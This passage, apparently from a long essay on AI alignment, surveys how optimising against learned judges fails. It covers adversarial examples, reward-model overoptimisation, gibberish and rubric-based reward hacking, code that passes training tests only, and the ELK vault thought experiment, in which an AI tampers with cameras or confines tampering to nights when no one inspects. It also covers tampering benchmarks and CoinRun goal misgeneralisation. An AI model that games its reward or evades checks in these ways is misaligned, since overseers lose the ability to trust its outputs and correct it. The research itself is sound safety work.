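Commenters on the essay objected that drawing a typical face is a different task from finding the highest-scoring one. The generator behind Grace's pictures was trained against a second network, which learned to distinguish the generator's pictures from photographs. That second network is the closer equivalent of Hibbard's recogniser. The commenters expected that searching for the picture it scored highest would produce something grotesque. One compared this to writing, where the most probable essay might be a single word and the best essay is very untypical, so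 a writer who wants to produce the best one needs a reliable judge of quality.

Grace's defenders replied that nobody has to use a recogniser this way. Image generators combine a model of what pictures normally look like with a score that steers the output, and an AI could similarly choose among realistic plans. The objectors accepted that staying close to normal examples helps, but said that it sacrifices quality for typicality. The loss is small when the goal is an ordinary face, but much larger when people want a machine to do something new.

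In Hibbard's design, the learned recogniser supplies the AI's values, so its accuracy when engineers install it is what matters. Some commenters thought the comparison missed the point, because a superintelligence would certainly learn what people value and the question is whether it would care. However, this later understanding would not automatically replace the recogniser.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay includes "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face" as one example of an unwanted result, so it does not predict that networks would draw bad faces. Grace's evidence is good reason to doubt that a learned concept will lack some large, obvious part, but it provides little information about the inputs that a powerful search would find.

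### Small changes that fool a classifier

The clearest evidence about such searches comes from adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that robustness proofs are meant to rule out. Suppose a sigmoid unit classifies pictures with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5$. This can move a picture's score from −2.5 to 2.5, and the unit's output from 0.08 to 0.92. If the direction of each change is random instead, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.05. A search can therefore change the score a hundred times as much as random noise of the same size.

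For a deep network, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) reviews research on why this works. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. For instance, a picture of a bird altered to be classified as a bicycle would be labelled "bicycle". The new network still did well on ordinary pictures, so the faint patterns that attackers use must also be predictive in natural photographs, even though people don't notice them.

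In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on a million points to tell apart two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million new points. But most of the axes of its boundary were wrong, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres, though random testing would almost never find them.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the designers look for weights $w$ that solve

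$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(f_w(x + \delta), y) \right]$$

For each labelled picture $x$, the inner step searches for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that most increases the classifier's loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way. To fool it, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on their robust networks for photographs also changed what people reported seeing, even though the changes were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

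These results are relevant to a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles" in their boundaries, which a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would work given enough data and large enough networks. Davis sees the results with photographs as a clue in favour of Christiano's view.

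A commenter on the essay doubted that adversarial training could be extended to human values. The method needs a list of permitted changes and the correct label for each changed input. For photographs, designers can assume that a tiny change leaves the label the same. They can't assume this for a machine that can rearrange the world, and people may not know the right label for what it produces. A molecular smiley face is not a slightly altered photograph of a person, so training on such photographs may not prevent the error.

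### From recogniser to reward model

Hibbard's idea is close to how companies now train language models. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r$. People compare pairs of answers, and training fits the scores to their choices with the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

This is a sigmoid unit applied to the difference between two scores. If $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer $a$ is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Training uses the same logistic loss as the cow-and-camel unit. The comparisons provide little information about answers unlike any that people compared.

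Engineers then use the score in one of two main ways. With reinforcement learning, they train the language model to produce answers that score higher. With best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, though neither necessarily makes the score a goal that the language model pursues.

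The difference between recognising and maximising is easy to calculate for best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose the reward model is accurate except that it wildly overrates one answer in a thousand. A single answer then has a 0.1 per cent chance of being overrated. The chance rises to 63 per cent for the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers and 99.3 per cent for the highest-scoring of 5,000.

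### The peak in the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly optimising against a learned reward model goes wrong. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimised answers for the proxy's score, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

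They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives the same distribution of answers as the original and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-$n$ selection it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the improvement in the gold score followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy model. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve gives:

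| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues chose this form using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

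For true quality to fall, the proxy must become misleading as answers move away from its training data. The researchers give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer is always better, which will keep rewarding length past the point where extra length helps. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, true quality still rises by half a point on average for every point gained on the proxy.

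The experiment treats the gold model's score as the truth, so it leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Reward models have improved since 2022, but an unrestricted search can still exploit their errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked one that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. This reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and random strings of text fragments −3.4, so it did not score all nonsense highly. But when the researchers trained another model to search for high scores, it found meaningless text that averaged 43.8. All 800 of these responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

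Hibbard had expected that a good enough recogniser would not be fooled by something people can easily reject. This reward model judged ordinary answers well and rejected random gibberish, but it strongly preferred gibberish that a search had selected. The researchers did not limit how far the text could depart from ordinary language. Developers usually set such a limit, so normal training is much less likely to produce anything this extreme.

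### Judges with a checklist

Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Three stronger models, used only for evaluation, checked the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit, and measured the share that all three evaluators rejected:

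| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the evaluators' score had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's performance peaked after 200 steps and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judges often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or implied something without stating it. Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

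When strong models graded answers with the rubric, they rated the model trained with the strong judge higher than the original model, but without the rubric they rated the original higher. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The weak judge misapplied its criteria, while the strong judge applied them fairly well but the criteria were a poor target. The same two problems appear in the dispute over smiles. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a simple example of a poor target, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital and so gives full marks to an answer with another factual error.

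The evaluators in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were also language models. They agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so the results are reasonable evidence of true quality but not a measurement of it.

### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, or to penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correspond to real quality early in training. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score achievable at a given divergence, although they thought this might depend on their settings. Developers still have to decide where to stop, and *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often prevent possible improvements.

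The right stopping point depends on how much people's comparisons reveal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse an idealised case in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. The best of $2M$ such draws is on average no more than $\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ standard deviations above the mean. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

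$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

and developers should let $K$ grow only about as fast as $\ln M$. Data becomes a very expensive way to make further optimisation safe. Doubling the achievable gain means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy model and noise-free labels, their formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. Growth in proportion to $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, but growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1 per cent. The slow growth is therefore well supported in this setting, though its exact form is less certain. The labels again came from a model, and the tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

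A warning sign that needs no outside judge would also help. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much their model's answers changed when it was given the rubric. In every run, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the evaluators' score. When the training judge was weak, its score gave no such warning because it was still rising near the end of training.

### Fresh labels, several judges and automatic checks

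In a modern counterpart to Hibbard's 2004 revision, developers can periodically collect new comparisons of the language model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score under reinforcement learning. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as robust as the last. New comparisons correct errors that people can see in the answers, but not errors in people's own judgement.

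Another approach is to combine several reward models. Suppose three models score a strange answer 9, 2 and 3, and a good answer 6, 6 and 5. A system using only the first model would choose the strange answer, but a cautious system that compares each answer's lowest score would choose the good one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious scoring substantially reduced over-optimisation in earlier experiments, especially when the labels contained errors. Reward models with separate pretraining worked better together than copies that differed only in their fine-tuning, though all the models in an ensemble still sometimes made the same mistake.

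*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging several judges reduces the noise and any bias that only one of them has. But if they all prefer long or flattering answers, that preference remains in the average, and optimisation will keep exploiting it.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned judge with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. Confident prose does not affect the result, but the check may be incomplete. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies models whose code passes the tests used in training and fails a fuller set. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases,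 compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. The survey calls this comparison only suggestive, because it covers a single family of models. Programmers can find and add a missing test if they notice that the code is wrong, unlike a learned judge's preferences, which are hidden.

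## A vault monitor whose labellers cannot see the truth

Sometimes nobody can notice that an AI system has gone wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem through a thought experiment about a guarded diamond. It was the first technical report from the Alignment Research Center, which looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case.

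### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond and is full of machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

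This search could find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look perfect. But if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, its internal calculations probably contain the information that the plan interferes with the camera. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the predicted footage doesn't reveal it.

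More cameras would make tampering harder, but the report objects that a capable enough AI might fool them all, and that people shouldn't have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it. It would be better to ask the AI. Engineers could attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" For that one question, the reporter is a classifier with two classes. Its training examples come from situations simple enough for people to be confident about what happened.

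### Two reporters that fit every label

One possible reporter is the direct translator. It finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the room contains a diamond.

Another is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The two answer the question as follows:

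| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Thief takes it | Diamond on an obviously fake screen | No | No | Yes |
| Thief takes it | Diamond, with no visible sign of tampering | No | Yes | No |

More labels of the same kind only add examples of the first three rows. Only a labeller who knew about the tampering could correctly label an example of the fourth row. A labeller who didn't know would answer "yes", and that label would favour the human simulator, which reproduces human mistakes.

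In the smiling faces example, one answer from a person about a disputed image was enough to choose between two classifiers, but a person asked about the disputed vault footage would give the wrong answer. A reporter that is a human simulator would also approve plans that fool people, which would leave the AI free to choose them.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* claims only that the labels don't prevent training from producing the human simulator, not that it would. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that such a reporter need not want to look good to anyone. It has learned to reason about human-level questions by itself instead of consulting the predictor, so its ability doesn't extend to harder ones.

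### Better labellers

Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it fails. The case doesn't have to be likely, because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become.

The builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers in training. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, can fit the operator's labels and still fail later, when the AI exploits a property of transistors that no person understands.

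AI assistants could teach people more physics, or whatever else they needed to know. The breaker replies that gradient descent may produce some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The labels would still be limited to what people and their assistants understood.

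A more speculative proposal is to search for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people could use it to predict the footage but not to label what had happened.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, designers can try to change the inductive bias. A penalty on complexity may help as long as the translator is simpler than the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The size of that model is fixed, but the translator grows as the predictor's way of representing the world becomes less like a person's. Suppose the simulator needs a million parameters. The penalty would favour a translator that needs 10,000, but if the predictor represented the vault as atoms and the translator needed two million, the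 penalty would favour the simulator.

A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, although the translator can save time by reusing the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues consider this penalty more promising, provided that the training questions are hard enough to make simulating a person slow.

Designers could also penalise a reporter for relying on the last stages of the predictor's calculations, where the footage appears. The breaker responds by describing a careful thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter penalised for using later stages could learn to answer "yes" at that point.

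Comparing answers across situations might expose a simulator. If two break-ins are nearly identical and a person could see the tampering in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. However, a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

The Alignment Research Center later held a competition for new proposals. It evaluated 30 from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, but also published counterexamples it thought would defeat several approaches. One idea, discussed in *some hacky elk ideas*, is to hold back whole kinds of sensor data as a check. This works best if faking the withheld data takes different work from faking the rest. The same post points out that readings from before the tampering may reveal it to the predictor, which has learned which signs matter, while people haven't.

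### The strawberry and the pixels

Yudkowsky's Arbital note *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes an earlier form of the problem. Designers want an AI to do something with strawberries, so they hold up objects in front of its webcam and label each one. The AI receives only pixels. The designers want it to learn whether a strawberry caused the pixels, but a rule about the pixels themselves fits the same labels. An AI that learned the pixel rule could achieve its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

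The page proposes testing whether an algorithm that can fake its own input still pursues the real object. Someone would have to build this algorithm with a causal model of its surroundings and the ability to learn concepts at any level of that model, including the raw sense data.

Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* narrows the task to conveying "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". It sets aside side effects, such as mugging people for strawberries, and philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is. One commenter objected that such problems are hard to think about without a specification of what a goal and a concept are, and roughly what the whole system looks like. The reply defined a concept as something that sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances. The SmartVault, with its separate predictor, search and reporter, supplies much of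 the detail the commenter wanted.

### Gliders behind two sensors

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates one way to identify a cause from sensor readings. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

Some scientists don't know the rules and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports whether its own cell is alive. In the example, each fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps. This actually happens on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B, and train a model to predict the readings.

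Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10 per cent of cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. Gliders now exist inside the model, but without labels. The proposal is to search for an explanation of why the model produces so many A–B patterns. Treating every cell as independent explains none of the excess. A better explanation is that the five cells of a glider appear by chance (with a probability of about 0.004 per cent per cell), nothing blocks the glider, and it crosses A and then B. This predicts A–B patterns on about 0.004 per cent of steps, forty times the rate expected from coincidence but less than half the true rate.

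The explanation can then serve as a detector. Given a new A–B pattern, the scientists check whether a glider appeared and had a clear path. For the vault, they would explain why the camera usually shows a diamond in the training data, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the footage a new plan would produce, which wouldn't require anyone to recognise the tampering.

Other causes may contribute a little to the correlation. If gliders explain 99.99 per cent of it and a different pattern explains the rest, the scientists can require explanations to cover only 99.9 per cent. An explanation that leaves out the rare pattern still qualifies, so the detector will flag any case that depends on that pattern.

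But the detector may also flag genuine gliders, such as those produced by a Game of Life structure called a glider gun. The explanation above covers only gliders that appear at random at the start. The Alignment Research Center accepts that flagging everything unusual might be useful but wouldn't solve the problem. It tentatively suggests looking for the latest common cause of both readings, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever made it.

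A second difficulty is that every new case has some rare property. An explanation might be split into one part for cases with that property and another for cases without it, and the second part would still cover nearly all the training data. The detector would then flag every new case. The post suggests ways to forbid such splits, but its explanations are too informal to show whether the restrictions would work. If they did, the same method should pick out a real strawberry as the usual common cause of a certain shape, colour and flavour.

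### A benchmark for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may change the list or the tools for inspecting it. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents are as shiny as a diamond, are as hard as a diamond, and include the word "Diamond" when printed. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other code has rigged the shine check and the printed description, so all three measurements are positive.

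The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40 per cent are real positives, with the diamond present and all measurements positive, and 10 per cent are fake positives. Every measurement is negative in another 35 per cent, and the measurements disagree in the remaining 15 per cent. The detector receives the programs and measurements, but no ground-truth labels for the untrusted programs.

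Three other datasets have the same structure:

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI | Will it make its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | Best method far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition? | Three features of an edited version | Best method above the baselines, below the ceiling |
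| Computer functions | Is the function correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | No method beat the simplest baselines |

The score is an AUC, as for the pneumonia classifier, but here it measures how often a detector ranks a real positive above a fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true labels. For the vault programs, the paper's results section describes the four methods as not close to this ceiling, but its summary table describes them as close. On the stories, some detectors trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fake positives above real ones.

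The most successful method on the stories trains a detector to recognise examples in which the measurements disagree, since disagreement can be a sign of failed tampering. Suppose a thief has an 80 per cent chance of fooling each of three independent sensors. The thief fools all three in 51 per cent of attempts and only one or two in 48 per cent. These failures give the designers examples of something like tampering that nobody has to label. The text and function datasets contain no strong evidence of failed attempts, which Roger and colleagues think makes them less realistic.

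The examples were also fixed in advance. No AI was searching for programs that would get past the detector, as the SmartVault's planner would.

### Truth and more prominent features

The detectors search a language model's activations for a direction that represents truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature stands out more than truth. They compared methods that learn from easy labelled questions with methods that use no labels. One of the methods without labels looks for a direction along which a statement and its contradiction get confident, opposite scores. Many features besides truth have this property.

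In one test, the model had to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a distraction to one solution at random, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. Performance fell most when the distraction was most prominent. Another test used political statements whose accuracy was uncorrelated with their political leaning. Most methods classified the statements by leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

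The team also varied the balance of the training set, which matters for a vault because most nights pass without a theft. In a test on computer commands, 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe. A third set of tests mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods were less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current models, so the results may not hold for a network with a clearer representation of the truth.

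### Describing the labeller to the model

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to use a model's knowledge of its labellers' faults. During training, each prompt describes who will judge the answer. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a better judge than any in training.

In their arithmetic test, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model says whether it is correct. The model earns 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting it, where $s$ measures how much the judge likes agreement and varies from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. At test time, the prompt describes a judge with $s = 0$. Averaged over nine runs, models trained with descriptions of the judge wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without them. But in three of the nine runs,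 the trained model kept the original model's tendency to agree.

A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted answers, each with a description of its slant, and then asked the model for unbiased answers. An automated grader rated 64.8 per cent of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after ordinary training on the same slanted answers. The figure was 82.0 per cent before either kind of training, so including the descriptions prevented slightly less than half of the drop.

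The arithmetic result is weaker evidence about the vault than it may seem. The researchers knew every correct sum and used these sums to calculate the rewards, and whenever $s$ was below 1, the truth earned a higher reward than agreement. A vault's designers have no correctly labelled examples of undetectable theft to use in this way.

### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem and proves a limit on what training can guarantee. Its main example is an AI that reads a weather report listing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which the report doesn't state.

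The situation can be drawn as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, running from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the answer. A variable is observable for someone making a decision if it feeds directly into that decision, and latent otherwise. Sunshine is latent for the developers, which is what matters here. They can't see it, so the training reward can't depend on it directly.

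An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world. For a question about a variable $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest if

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

where $P_A$ is the probability in the agent's model and $o$ is what the agent observes. A football referee who trusts a linesman with 99 per cent accuracy can therefore be honest and wrong. For a capable enough agent whose observations settle the answer, honest and truthful answers coincide, which suggests that rewarding true answers might produce honesty.

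### The theorem

An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could return either one. In the theorem, the evaluator, which may be a person, rewards answers that match its own best guess. It makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. A strategy that is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions may then return an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

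Suppose the evaluator sees only the temperature. In the training reports, warm days are always sunny and cold days always overcast, so the evaluator is always right. Giving the most probable state of the sky and giving the answer that the evaluator would give are different goals, but the same answers achieve both in training. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable on the training reports, and an indifferent strategy may return it. On a cold, dry, still day when the three measurements together suggest sunshine, an honest agent would answer "sunny", but the agent that simulates the evaluator would answer "overcast" because the day is cold.

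This is the same problem as the email filter's, but with agents instead of rules. The proof relies on a more general result about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions.

A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes in training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward. If the training reports included cold, sunny days that the evaluator marked as overcast, training would reward the wrong answer. Random mistakes need not have this effect. The theorem needs extra conditions, including that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

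The main theorem shows that an indifferent strategy can't guarantee an honest agent. It doesn't give the probability of a dishonest one, and such a strategy could still return an honest agent every time anybody used it. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. But a strategy that scores only behaviour can still have an inductive bias. If developers could show that this bias always selects the honest agent, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply.

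### Routes that stay open

The assumption of indifference is the most open to challenge, because gradient descent is more likely to learn some rules than others. In the hopeful case Harris and colleagues describe, people's feedback is nearly right and a pretrained model already represents the right concept well, so the simplest fit to the feedback may be the intended behaviour. They cite experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some of its mistakes. But they expect systematic mistakes to survive, because a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can explain many labels at once. In the vault example, a general bias towards simple rules does not determine which reporter training would produce, because either could be the simpler one.

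Designers can also use the model's internals, either by training a detector on its activations or by switching off features, as with the biography classifier. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that use this information to prefer honest agents. But someone still has to identify the right internal feature, and the political statements example shows how a method can pick the wrong one.

Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out the case Christiano and colleagues consider central, in which the predictor has nothing that corresponds to a diamond. An indifferent strategy already fails in the easier case, where the variables are shared, so dropping the assumption wouldn't make the strategy work and would make honesty harder to define.

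Finally, developers can sometimes make a latent variable observable. Astronomers inferred the position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from the predicted place. Similarly, a person can check the reporter's answer by opening the vault and testing the diamond. This provides a correct label for that night, but an AI that can predict inspections could limit its tampering to nights when nobody will open the vault.

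## Coin-seeking agents and the question of goals inside a classifier

The proof about the weather reporter relies on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. Researchers have repeatedly produced this failure in small agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. A classifier only outputs a label, so it is less clear that it could pursue anything. That depends on what counts as a goal and what a network would need to have one.

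### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

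The designers specified the reward correctly, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, just as shape and background indicated the same label in every training photograph of a cow or camel.

Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the failure, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava, so the difference is weak evidence that it was looking for the coin.

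Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three mazes:

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Cheese maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89%) |
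| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with few keys | More keys than chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Choosing the gem is an error only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training mazes did not show which they cared about. The keys are a different kind of case, because the agent kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use. In training, each key was useful because chests were plentiful.

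More varied training helped. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In the cheese maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent's exact goal is also hard to identify. The training method uses two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Reaching the wall therefore describes the critic's goal, but the actor's is better described as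 moving right.

### Definitions based on behaviour

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the system takes. In one, the system is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. In the other, it is a device following a fixed rule that optimises nothing. The agent explanation gives the path the probability

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

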